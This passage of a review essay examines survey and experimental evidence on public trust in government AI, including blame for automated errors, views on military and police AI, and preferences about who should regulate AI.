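When respondents read about a problem as well as the benefits, trust was about a point lower than when they read about the benefits alone. This supports principal-agent theory's prediction that awareness of these problems can outweigh the benefits. It does not test the predicted decline over time, because respondents read about the benefits and the problem together.

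The experiment also cannot show which problem matters most. In the pre-test, reading about poor contestability lowered people's belief that they could challenge an unfair decision by 0.9 points, but reading about dependency lowered it by 0.7 and reading about secrecy by 0.8. People may have reacted mainly to the alarming tone of the descriptions rather than to the specific problem in each. The wording was strong, and one tax version ends by calling the system a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus".

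Participants also never read about a human office that was fast, or about one that kept its criteria secret and ignored objections. Better service could therefore explain some of the rise in trust, and bad government some of the fall, whether or not AI is involved.

Wuttke and colleagues describe the effects as consistent across the three areas, but welfare was a partial exception. Praise of AI raised trust most there, by 0.67 points. Dependency and poor contestability lowered it by only 0.24 and 0.20 points compared with human officials, and either difference could be due to chance. The human version described waits of four to six weeks and hardship for people who needed money urgently, which may have made respondents more forgiving of AI. Respondents still felt much less in control when they read about any of the three problems.

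Respondents also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. About 45% wanted more after reading about human officials, but only 23% did after reading about AI's benefits. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that people who read about the benefits thought the AI in the description was enough. After reading about a problem, between 66% and 71% wanted less AI.

### Appeal to a human

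The versions about contestability provide some evidence on the right to a human review. In the tax version, an auditor officially signs every assessment, but there are so many that most go through unread. AI also handles the first objection, and only a taxpayer who goes to court has a right to a review by a human clerk. In the welfare version, a human also looks at the case only after an AI review. In the bail version, courts presume the system is right unless the defendant proves otherwise.

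These descriptions made people feel much less in control, although two of them included a formal human sign-off. In the tax case, the right to a human review did not reassure people much, presumably because few taxpayers could afford to use it. An agency that relies on either safeguard might therefore lose public support once people learn how the safeguard works in practice.

However, no version offered a quick and cheap appeal to a human. The experiment shows that people dislike obstacles to appeal, but it leaves open whether removing them would restore people's sense of control and whether the appeal has to go to a human. Researchers could test the second question by describing two equally fast reviews with the same success rate, one by an official and one by a second AI system.

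### Who should answer for AI, and to whom

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, ran an experiment with 978 people in China that varied who had to answer for the use of AI and to whom. Respondents imagined that a city's social security bureau used AI to calculate their subsidy and that staff then confirmed the amount. The AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it had to answer to a supervisory group of either political leaders, experts or citizens. Each respondent judged three of the nine possible pairings for trust, acceptance and fairness.

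Respondents considered officials the most suitable account givers and the AI system the least suitable. They considered citizens the most suitable account holders, regardless of who had to answer to them, and experts the least suitable overall. Political leaders were about as suitable as citizens when developers had to answer, and were least suitable when the AI itself did.

The differences were very small. For trust, the gap between officials and developers was 0.15 standard deviations, and the gap between human account givers and the AI system was 0.03. Both are below 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect. Wang and colleagues argue that the effects would be larger if something had gone wrong in the story, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also excluded 578 of the 1,672 people they recruited because those people failed an attention check that asked who answered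 to whom. If some pairings were harder to remember than others, these exclusions could have affected the comparison.

The result goes against Wang and colleagues' prediction that people would prefer experts to ordinary citizens as account holders. They based that prediction partly on the stealth democracy argument that people would rather leave politics to capable outsiders. Their explanation is that many Chinese experts have links to the government, so the public may not see them as independent.

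If they are right, the low rating for experts may not hold in countries where experts are more independent, and the result for political leaders may not hold where voters can remove them. In many democracies, a court or an ombudsman would be the obvious body to hold decision-makers to account, but the experiment included neither. The preference for officials over developers seems more likely to hold elsewhere, because officials are closer to the decision in any country. Findings from democracies may also not apply to China. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper on China's COVID-19 Health Code, re-examines the common assumption, based largely on research in democracies, that human involvement makes automated decisions more legitimate.

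Accountability may also matter more to people who lose from a decision. In three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China, *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* found that accountability mattered most for legitimacy when AI decisions brought losses, while effectiveness mattered more when the outcome was good. This could help explain why a small majority in the BCG survey accepted automated decisions that grant people something.

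People may blame the government less for errors when AI is involved. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness*, found that 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for public-sector errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. The Dutch experiment on discrimination found no such leniency towards public organisations. The two studies differ in country, type of error and question, any of which could explain the disagreement.

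### Blame when a human and a machine both make mistakes

Much of the evidence on shared blame comes from research on cars, where a human and a machine may both be able to prevent an accident. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, describes cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job is to correct the first. Either could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian, the second driver fails to intervene, and the pedestrian dies.

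In the first study, 786 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk in September 2017 rated how much blame each driver deserved for the death and how much each had caused it. The table combines the two ratings on a scale up to 100, using averages from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018).

| Main driver and second driver | Blame for the main driver | Blame for the second driver |
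|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

In this study, humans received about as much blame when they shared the car with a machine as with another human. Machines received 10 to 15 points less blame when they shared it with a human than with another machine.

People did not always blame machines less than humans. In another story, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into a pedestrian. A machine that swerved received 83.9 points of blame and a human 86.9, a difference too small to be reliable.

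When both drivers made mistakes, the gap in blame varied widely between studies. Humans received about 17 points more blame than machines in the first two studies, 11 points more in the fourth, and less than 3 points more in the fifth and largest, which had 2,000 participants. Humans received more blame each time, but the first studies probably overstate how much a human shields a machine from blame.

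Other researchers have found that people judge machines more harshly. *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues found that people assigned more blame and wanted more compensation when automation caused a crash than when a human did. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, also found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, whether the situation was harder for the vehicle or for the human. These results conflict with Awad and colleagues' finding on crashes in which only one driver makes a mistake. They conflict less with the finding on shared mistakes, because people could blame a machine heavily when it fails alone and still focus on the human when a human should have stopped it.

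A caseworker who approves a mistaken refusal is in a similar position to the human second driver. If people judge her in the same way, adding her to the process would protect the software's vendor more than it protects her. Awad and colleagues expect that similar patterns could appear outside driving, but they also mention a case that suggests otherwise. After a man released before trial became a suspect in a killing in San Francisco, public attention focused more on the risk-assessment algorithm than on the judge.

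People may also blame the human for something she could not have prevented. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) argues that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay alert while the car drives itself and then take over immediately, yet people still seem to hold them primarily responsible. An official who has a minute for each file could likewise be blamed for errors she had no time to catch.

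People can be held responsible for harm even when they have no control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, that compared people riding in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers for an identical injury to a pedestrian, although neither group was driving. They expected the occupants of driverless cars to foresee what might happen, but did not think they had more control. The result held in both China and South Korea, making it one of the few cross-national replications in this research.

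Participants in Zhai and colleagues' study did not consistently apply Matthias's principle that people are responsible only for what they control. If the public judges governments the same way, an agency could not escape responsibility by saying its software was unpredictable, because people might blame it for choosing unpredictable software.

### Blame and explanation in bail decisions

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied bail, a decision made by the state. They ran two US experiments with about 200 people each, using real defendants' records from Broward County, Florida. In the first, a judge followed a bail recommendation from either an AI program or a human adviser. In the second, either an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Each participant read eight cases and rated several kinds of responsibility from −3 to 3.

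Participants blamed AI and humans about equally, both as advisers and as decision-makers. But they rated blame and the duty to compensate victims lowest of all the kinds of responsibility, so the similarity may partly reflect a reluctance to blame anyone. They assigned more responsibility to humans than to AI for carrying out the task and protecting people's rights, and they were less likely to think AI had the necessary authority and skills.

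Participants' strongest demand was that both AI and humans explain and justify their decisions, and in the second experiment they expected this of AI as much as of human judges. This fits Kiener's distinction between having to answer for a decision and deserving blame for it. People can want software to provide reasons and also want an official to answer for using it, so this result need not conflict with the Chinese finding that AI is the least legitimate account giver.

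Participants in the first experiment rated only the AI adviser, so the experiments do not show how people divide blame between a judge and an AI adviser. The samples were also young, and in both, more than half of the participants called themselves liberal and fewer than a fifth conservative.

### Jobs and trust in democracy

AI may affect a government's legitimacy even when the government is not using it. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports experiments with representative samples of 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. Some participants read about a future in which AI mainly replaces human labour, and others about one in which it mainly creates work. In both countries, those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically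 with future AI developments.

Each group read about one of two opposite futures, so the difference between them does not show how much the bad news lowered trust and how much the good news raised it. A third group that read nothing about jobs would have helped separate the two. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* makes clear that the researchers also did not test why the scenarios affected trust. People might have expected politicians to fail to protect them, or the gloomier text might have worsened their mood in general.

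Granulo and colleagues also analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced more work than it created were less satisfied with democracy, even after adjusting for political views and other characteristics. This link could also arise because dissatisfied people expect the worst from new technology. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the survey dates from 2021 and the average view of AI's effect on jobs was 3.16 on a five-point scale. That is only slightly above the midpoint of 3, though ScienceBlog describes it as well above. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about AI's effects on jobs among 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy.

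The researchers who ran the UK and US experiments suggest that governments could protect trust by telling people that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on work. This would make sense if governments then gave people such choices. If they did not, and many people lost their jobs, the reassurance could damage trust further.

### From written scenarios to real decisions

In all these experiments, people reacted to a written story about something that had not happened to them. Half of Wuttke and colleagues' respondents finished the survey, with its three cases, in six and a half minutes or less. Each case first asked them to imagine how their country worked, and the statements that followed also referred to "this country". Some respondents may have been rating the imaginary country, so a half-point fall in trust in the survey need not mean that they trusted their real government less afterwards.

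Experience can also change attitudes in ways that reading a scenario does not. The Society for Risk Analysis describes an earlier field experiment in which Liu and colleagues had 300 people ride in a partly automated car. The riders' trust rose and their negative feelings decreased. Similarly, a claimant who quickly receives the right benefit several times might stop worrying about who calculated it, while one who spends months challenging a mistake might become far angrier than anyone reading a scenario.

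Boffa and colleagues looked at behavior as well as opinions by checking whether respondents signed petitions on Change.org. Researchers could study accountability in a similar way by recording whether people appeal, complain or give up after an automated refusal.

Of the two main experiments on AI in government, one was run in the UK and the other in China, and they varied different things. So comparing them cannot show whether British and Chinese people differ on which officials should answer for AI, or whether efficient AI also makes Chinese people feel less in control. Researchers would need to run the same scenarios in both countries and question the same people again months later to see whether their reactions last.

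## Surveys on AI in warfare and policing

Soldiers and police officers use force on the state's behalf, so most theories of legitimacy predict strong objections to AI doing their work. Sparrow used the example of a machine that kills to develop his argument about responsibility. Surveys partly support the prediction. People are least willing to accept AI that kills without human involvement, but how many object depends heavily on how the pollster describes the weapon.

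### Six military uses of AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

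The uses differ in whether they involve lethal force and in how much they leave to the machine. The table gives the lowest and highest national averages for each use.

| Degree of automation | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports a decision | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes (5.04 to 5.50) | Identifying potential targets for future air strikes (4.67 to 5.41) |
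| AI recommends, with a human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes (4.94 to 5.47) | Suggesting attack options during combat (4.45 to 5.40) |
| AI acts by itself | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications (4.71 to 5.52) | Detecting and destroying enemy units "without human intervention" (3.89 to 5.06) |

In every country, people rated the three lethal uses lower on average than the three non-lethal ones, and they rated the autonomous lethal system lowest of all. That system's average rating was 3.89 in the UK, 4.15 in Germany, 4.31 in the US and 5.06 in Taiwan. Only the British average was below 4, the middle of the scale (the paper mistakenly puts the middle at 3.5). Its margin of error is about 0.14, so British opinion may be evenly balanced. Individual answers varied a lot, especially in Europe and the US, so many people may have rejected the system outright despite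 these averages.

The first two rows of the table describe AI assisting and the third describes AI acting alone. No item described an attack by AI that a human could stop, so the survey omits one of the four levels of human control. The effect of automation is also hard to isolate, because only the item on the lethal system included the words "without human intervention", while the item on drones left open whether anyone was supervising them. This difference in wording may be one reason full automation lowered support so much more for the lethal uses. In Italy, Spain, Taiwan and China, people rated the drones slightly higher than the advice on evacuation routes.

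Respondents were fairly comfortable with AI that finds targets for air strikes, perhaps because they assumed an officer would check the targets. Jungherr and colleagues mention reports that in 2026 AI helped the US hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time. An officer approving targets at that speed could have as little influence as a caseworker who clicks "approve" on every recommendation.

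In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unrated. The national averages cover only those who answered, so they probably overstate support slightly.

### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues then tested which attitudes were associated with support. The table shows how much higher or lower support was, on the seven-point scale, for each extra point on an attitude, holding the other attitudes, age, gender and education constant.

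| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Military force is acceptable (hawkishness) | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| International rules and institutions work | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Lethal autonomy is wrong in principle | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Belief in AI's benefits was by far the strongest predictor of attitudes to military AI. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people judge military AI largely as they judge AI in general, and suggest that experience with everyday AI, such as smart toasters, might matter more than fear of killer robots. But the survey did not measure such experience for this analysis. Its questions on benefits asked whether AI would boost the economy, help governments plan and manage crises, help parties communicate with voters and help humanity deal with existential threats.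 Two of these come close to asking whether AI is useful to a government in an emergency, so it is not surprising that people who agreed also favoured AI in the army.

Principled opposition combined three statements: that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. It made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together, which makes sense because a person can think it wrong for a machine to kill and still want one to find an evacuation route. But people with stronger principled opposition were clearly less supportive of the autonomous lethal system.

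Even there, the link between agreeing with the three statements and rating the system lower was surprisingly weak. Someone who completely agreed with all three would rate the system only about 0.4 points lower than someone who was neutral. If people applied the statements directly to the system, the difference should be several times larger.

One likely reason is that the item described an "AI-controlled defence system" that destroys "enemy units". Respondents could have pictured a battery shooting down missiles or drones, with no machine deciding to kill anybody. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the system described was defensive, and expect principled opposition to matter more for an offensive weapon. A 2024 Japanese survey by Arai and Matsumoto, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises, also found some preference for using lethal autonomous weapons to defend the homeland.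 It found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

People in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who distrusted Russia supported military AI slightly more, as did people in the UK and the US who trusted the United States. Each point of trust or distrust was associated with a difference of 0.06 points or less in support. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support.

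### Why people who fear AI might support its military use

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, including of the autonomous lethal system. The researchers had predicted that these people would oppose military use.

One proposed explanation is that some respondents may fear AI because it is powerful, and want their own army to have it before an enemy does. American polls show that this reasoning appeals to a good number of people. In a Gallup survey, 48% of Americans opposed their country developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 39% supported it, but 53% were in favour if other countries developed them first. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a similar result from a 2018 survey by West, in which support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were doing the same. The explanation also requires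 that the people who changed their answer were the ones most afraid of AI, and neither survey shows this.

They also suggest that people who rate AI as very risky simply consider it important, and so expect it to do a lot of good and a lot of harm.

Another possible explanation is that some people agree with most statements put to them, or pick high numbers whatever the question. The survey measured risks, benefits and confidence in international rules with statements that respondents could agree with, so this habit would make all three rise together with support. It would also hide part of any negative link between support and principled opposition. Jungherr and colleagues had expected confidence in international rules to lower support too, but it had the same small positive link to support as risk did.

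This habit seems to have affected some of the survey's other answers. In Taiwan, people on average agreed that the island should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31 out of 7). They agreed slightly more that the use of military force is never justified (5.48). Many people probably agreed with both. Translation could have contributed, but Italians and Germans also leaned towards agreeing with both statements.

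An American poll from the same period shows how much this could matter. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by an AI policy advocacy group, surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. In it, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement, and 11% disagreed. When asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% disagreed and 29% agreed. Support for human control was therefore 18 points higher when people could express it by agreeing. The two questions are not exact opposites, since a general could use judgement in choosing where to send a weapon that then picks its own targets, but few respondents probably drew that distinction.

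### Why earlier polls found more opposition

Opposition to autonomous weapons was much higher in older international polls. The best known come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a treaty banning such weapons.

Ipsos surveyed 18,795 people in 26 countries for the campaign in late 2018 (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...*, 2019). 61% opposed using fully autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. In a similar study in January 2017, 56% were opposed. Ipsos ran the next survey in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021 and again found 61% opposed (*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). India was the only country where a majority (56%) was in favour, although the Indian sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

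In October 2019 the campaign also had YouGov ask people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that 73% were in favour and 13% against. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign and coordinated it at the time.

The table compares the 2020 poll with two answers from the 2026 survey. The 2020 figures come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. That poll did not cover Finland or Taiwan.

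| Country | Opposed to lethal autonomous weapons, 2020 | Autonomous lethal system is appropriate, 2026 (1 to 7) | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control, 2026 (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 56% | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 68% | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | – | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| US | 55% | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 47% | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 59% | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 66% | 4.87 | 6.09 |
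| China | 53% | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | – | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The ARI poll found 57% of Americans against AI weapons that decide to kill, within days of the end of a survey in which Americans mildly approved of an autonomous system that destroys enemy units. Attitudes can hardly have changed that fast, so the questions must account for much of the difference. Opinion may also have softened after 2020, as drones with some autonomy became a visible part of Russia's war in Ukraine and many people started using AI themselves, but the last column shows that people in 2026 still overwhelmingly agreed with the principle behind the campaign.

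Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons, and contrasted them with existing drones, whose targets humans choose. Both details draw attention to the absence of a human and suggest that something may be wrong. The 2026 item also mentioned this absence, but it referred to defence and enemy units and did not mention killing. The campaign had an interest in finding opposition, yet its question describes the weapons more explicitly than the 2026 item does. The two measures give very different results for Spain, which was among the most opposed of these countries in 2020 and among the most approving in 2026. Britain moved in the opposite direction.

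A ban on autonomous weapons would bind other countries too, so a person can consistently support one and still want their own country to build the weapons if others refuse to give them up. The 73% of Europeans who favoured working for a treaty may therefore include many who would react like the Americans in the Gallup survey.

### Moral objections and fear of mistakes

In 2020, Ipsos also asked opponents of autonomous weapons for their reasons, and 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% worried that the weapons would be "unaccountable", and 42% worried about technical failures. Respondents could pick several reasons from a list, so the word "unaccountable" came from Ipsos. More opponents chose accountability than technical failure, as we would expect if the responsibility gap concerns ordinary people as well as philosophers. This also suggests that making the weapons more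 reliable would not satisfy every opponent.

Experiments suggest that reliability matters more than these answers imply. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes its researchers' experiment in the US, Brazil, Germany and China, published as *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues). The researchers varied the stated risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about targeting risks affected support similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall, and were nearly the most supportive in the nine-country survey.

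*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a researcher's account of their own earlier American experiment, reports that people were more supportive of autonomous weapons when the weapons would work better than the alternatives or protect US troops. Such details would make little difference if everyone who said that machines should not kill meant it without exception. Some probably do, while others probably give the moral reason because it is the easiest to state when they don't know how well the weapon would perform.

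People may also feel differently about the weapons their country uses and those used against them. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites, 71% would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than an autonomous one. Some respondents may have thought a machine would be no worse than a hostile human.

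### Police use of AI

The nine-country project also asked about policing. Jungherr's *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* covers six uses: live facial recognition, border surveillance, monitoring of public spaces, automated searches of evidence, identifying suspects by combining data, and predicting crime. He describes a pattern similar to the one for military AI. Publics were broadly permissive, and the belief that AI is beneficial was again among the main predictors of support. Trust in institutions and concerns about security were also linked to support, and he concludes that attitudes to AI in policing are "not just privacy attitudes in disguise".

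On policing, China and Taiwan were again the most supportive and the UK was again near the bottom. The US came last, though on military AI it ranked above the UK, Finland and Germany. Americans may be more willing to give powerful tools to an army that acts abroad than to police who could use them at home. One reason may be trust in the United States as a world power, which people can have without trusting their local police. In the military survey, this trust went with more support for military AI in the US.

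In IE University's 2024 survey of ten European countries, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported the police and military using AI, including facial recognition and biometric data for surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI*. Support reached 84.7% in Romania, while 32.1% of French respondents were opposed. The question combined the police with the military, so the results can't show whether support differed between the two, as it did in the US.

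In the UK, Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025) reports more than 60% support, along with calls for more oversight and accountability.

Most of these police uses help officers find or watch people, but don't specify who acts on the result. A match from a facial recognition camera might prompt an officer to look at a photograph, or it might be enough for an arrest. So we can't tell from support for the camera whether people would let AI decide whom to detain. Most people in the same IE University survey opposed using AI for parole decisions, so many Europeans would accept AI for catching suspects but not for deciding whether to release prisoners.

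Jungherr advises governments that want support for such tools to talk about what technology contributes to society, not only about individual applications. His data do not establish that this would work, because people who already like AI may approve of both its civilian and police uses for some other reason. A government could test the advice by telling a random half of respondents about AI's benefits in medicine or the economy, then asking everyone about facial recognition.

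## Surveys and citizens' panels on rules for AI

Governments both use AI and write the rules for everyone else who builds or uses it. Surveys on those rules cover what the rules should achieve, who should write them and whom people trust to enforce them. Large majorities want some kind of regulation, but they agree much less about who should be in charge of it.

### Safety, innovation and who writes the rules

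In the broadest experiment on these questions, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 members of online panels in December 2025. At least 2,000 people took part in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. They were first asked how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". On a scale from 1 to 7, the overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

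Respondents then compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal had three features, which varied at random:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- **Who develops the rules:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

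People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a difference of 12 points. This makes the preference look weaker than it was. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so safety could neither win nor lose. In the other 57%, people must have picked safety about 61% of the time to produce the overall figure:

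0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × 0.61 ≈ 0.56.

The other two preferences were much weaker. Respondents favored government authorities over technology firms by about 3 points, and international rules over national ones by about the same margin.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature raised a proposal's chance of being chosen in each country. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative, and an asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically clear.

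| Country | Safety, not innovation | Government, not firms | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| US | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

China is the main exception. Its respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation and had by far the strongest preference for government rules, but they barely favoured safety over innovation. They were also the only ones who preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people care more about growth in countries that have large AI industries and more economic catching up to do.

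Indian respondents' preference for safety also falls just short of statistical significance. The Indian sample had so few people with little education that the weighting counted some respondents about 17 times as much as the average respondent, which makes the result less precise. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China.

Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms. The preference seems to come from the questions about the workplace, since it did not appear for policing or warfare.

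Across all seven countries, people had no clear preference between governments and firms on workplace rules. They preferred governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. Surprisingly, this means people chose technology firms' rules for military AI almost as often as governments' rules. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points.

Some respondents probably did not read the proposals closely. About 39% failed an attention check, and people chose the first proposal 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did. Because the order was random, this did not favour any particular feature, but careless answers make every preference look weaker. Among people who passed the check, Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences. Inattention therefore explains little of the near tie between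 governments and firms, and many people may not mind much which one writes the rules.

The wording may also have favored safety. "People's safety against AI harms" mentions a danger and who would be protected, while "technological innovation in AI" does not mention anyone who would benefit. The researchers tried to correct for this by introducing each topic with a description of AI's benefits and risks.

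Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and these ratings were much closer together. Aiming for safety raised a proposal's rating by only 0.22 points. Even the least popular combination, national rules that technology firms develop to promote innovation, would get about 4.5, above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg warn that governments pursuing such policies may face public resistance, but the ratings suggest that many people would tolerate the policies, at least until something went wrong.

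People with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these, and an 8.6-point stronger preference for government rules. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, the kind of people who usually write regulations care less about safety than the people those regulations affect.

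Human control was not one of the features. Someone who chose safety might have wanted a rule that requires an official to make every decision, or one that requires a company to test its software and then lets it run by itself.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

People in the experiment had to choose between governments and technology firms, but many might prefer another body. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, gave American adults a longer list of bodies that could determine how such AI develops. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth.

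In a Fox News poll in December 2025, American voters were divided over who should regulate AI. Only 11% chose the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation. Men and voters aged 65 and over preferred Congress, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor itself. Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, who would be doing that monitoring, while 74% had little or none. Some voters who chose the industry may have done so because they doubt that Congress understands the technology.

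In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. The median share across countries was 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China, according to Pew's *How People Around the World View AI*. Many people trusted their own country more than any other regulator, as Pew's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* reports.

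Americans were an exception to that pattern of trust in one's own country. Among them, 44% trusted the US to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, while 43% trusted the EU to do so. A few months into a Republican presidency, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the US on this, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

Trust in the EU to regulate AI also varied among its members. About seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted it to do so, compared with about four in ten in Greece and Italy. Trust was only slightly higher in EU countries than elsewhere, with medians of 54% and 48%.

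These answers seem to reflect people's general feelings about each power more than knowledge of its AI rules. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. Only 7% of Japanese adults trusted China to regulate AI, and few of the rest are likely to know much about Chinese regulation.

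Pew's results don't necessarily conflict with the preference for international rules that Lundgren and Tallberg found in five of seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents read about rules "agreed internationally by many countries", which their own government would presumably help to write. A Brazilian could want a treaty on military AI and still not trust the US, the EU or China to regulate AI.

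People who are more worried about AI also tend to trust regulators less. In Greece, 62% of those mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned. Pew Research Center found similar patterns when it asked about the US, China and people's own countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky are more likely to want it regulated. A government that passes strict rules may therefore find it hard to reassure the people who asked for them.

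There is some sign of this in the US. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, majorities of every age group and education level doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Ipsos's AI Monitor among other surveys, reports that people's trust in their own governments to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe. In Ipsos's *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), 79% of respondents across many countries agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI.

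In the same Ipsos survey, 54% trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted other people not to. Some people who consider AI fairer than humans must still want companies to tell them when they use it, so a wish for rules doesn't always come from thinking that AI is worse.

### Fear of losing control of AI

People who are happy for software to process tax returns may still fear that much more powerful AI could escape human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an American poll about this fear from late September 2026. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

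About eight in ten Americans said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans agreed. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

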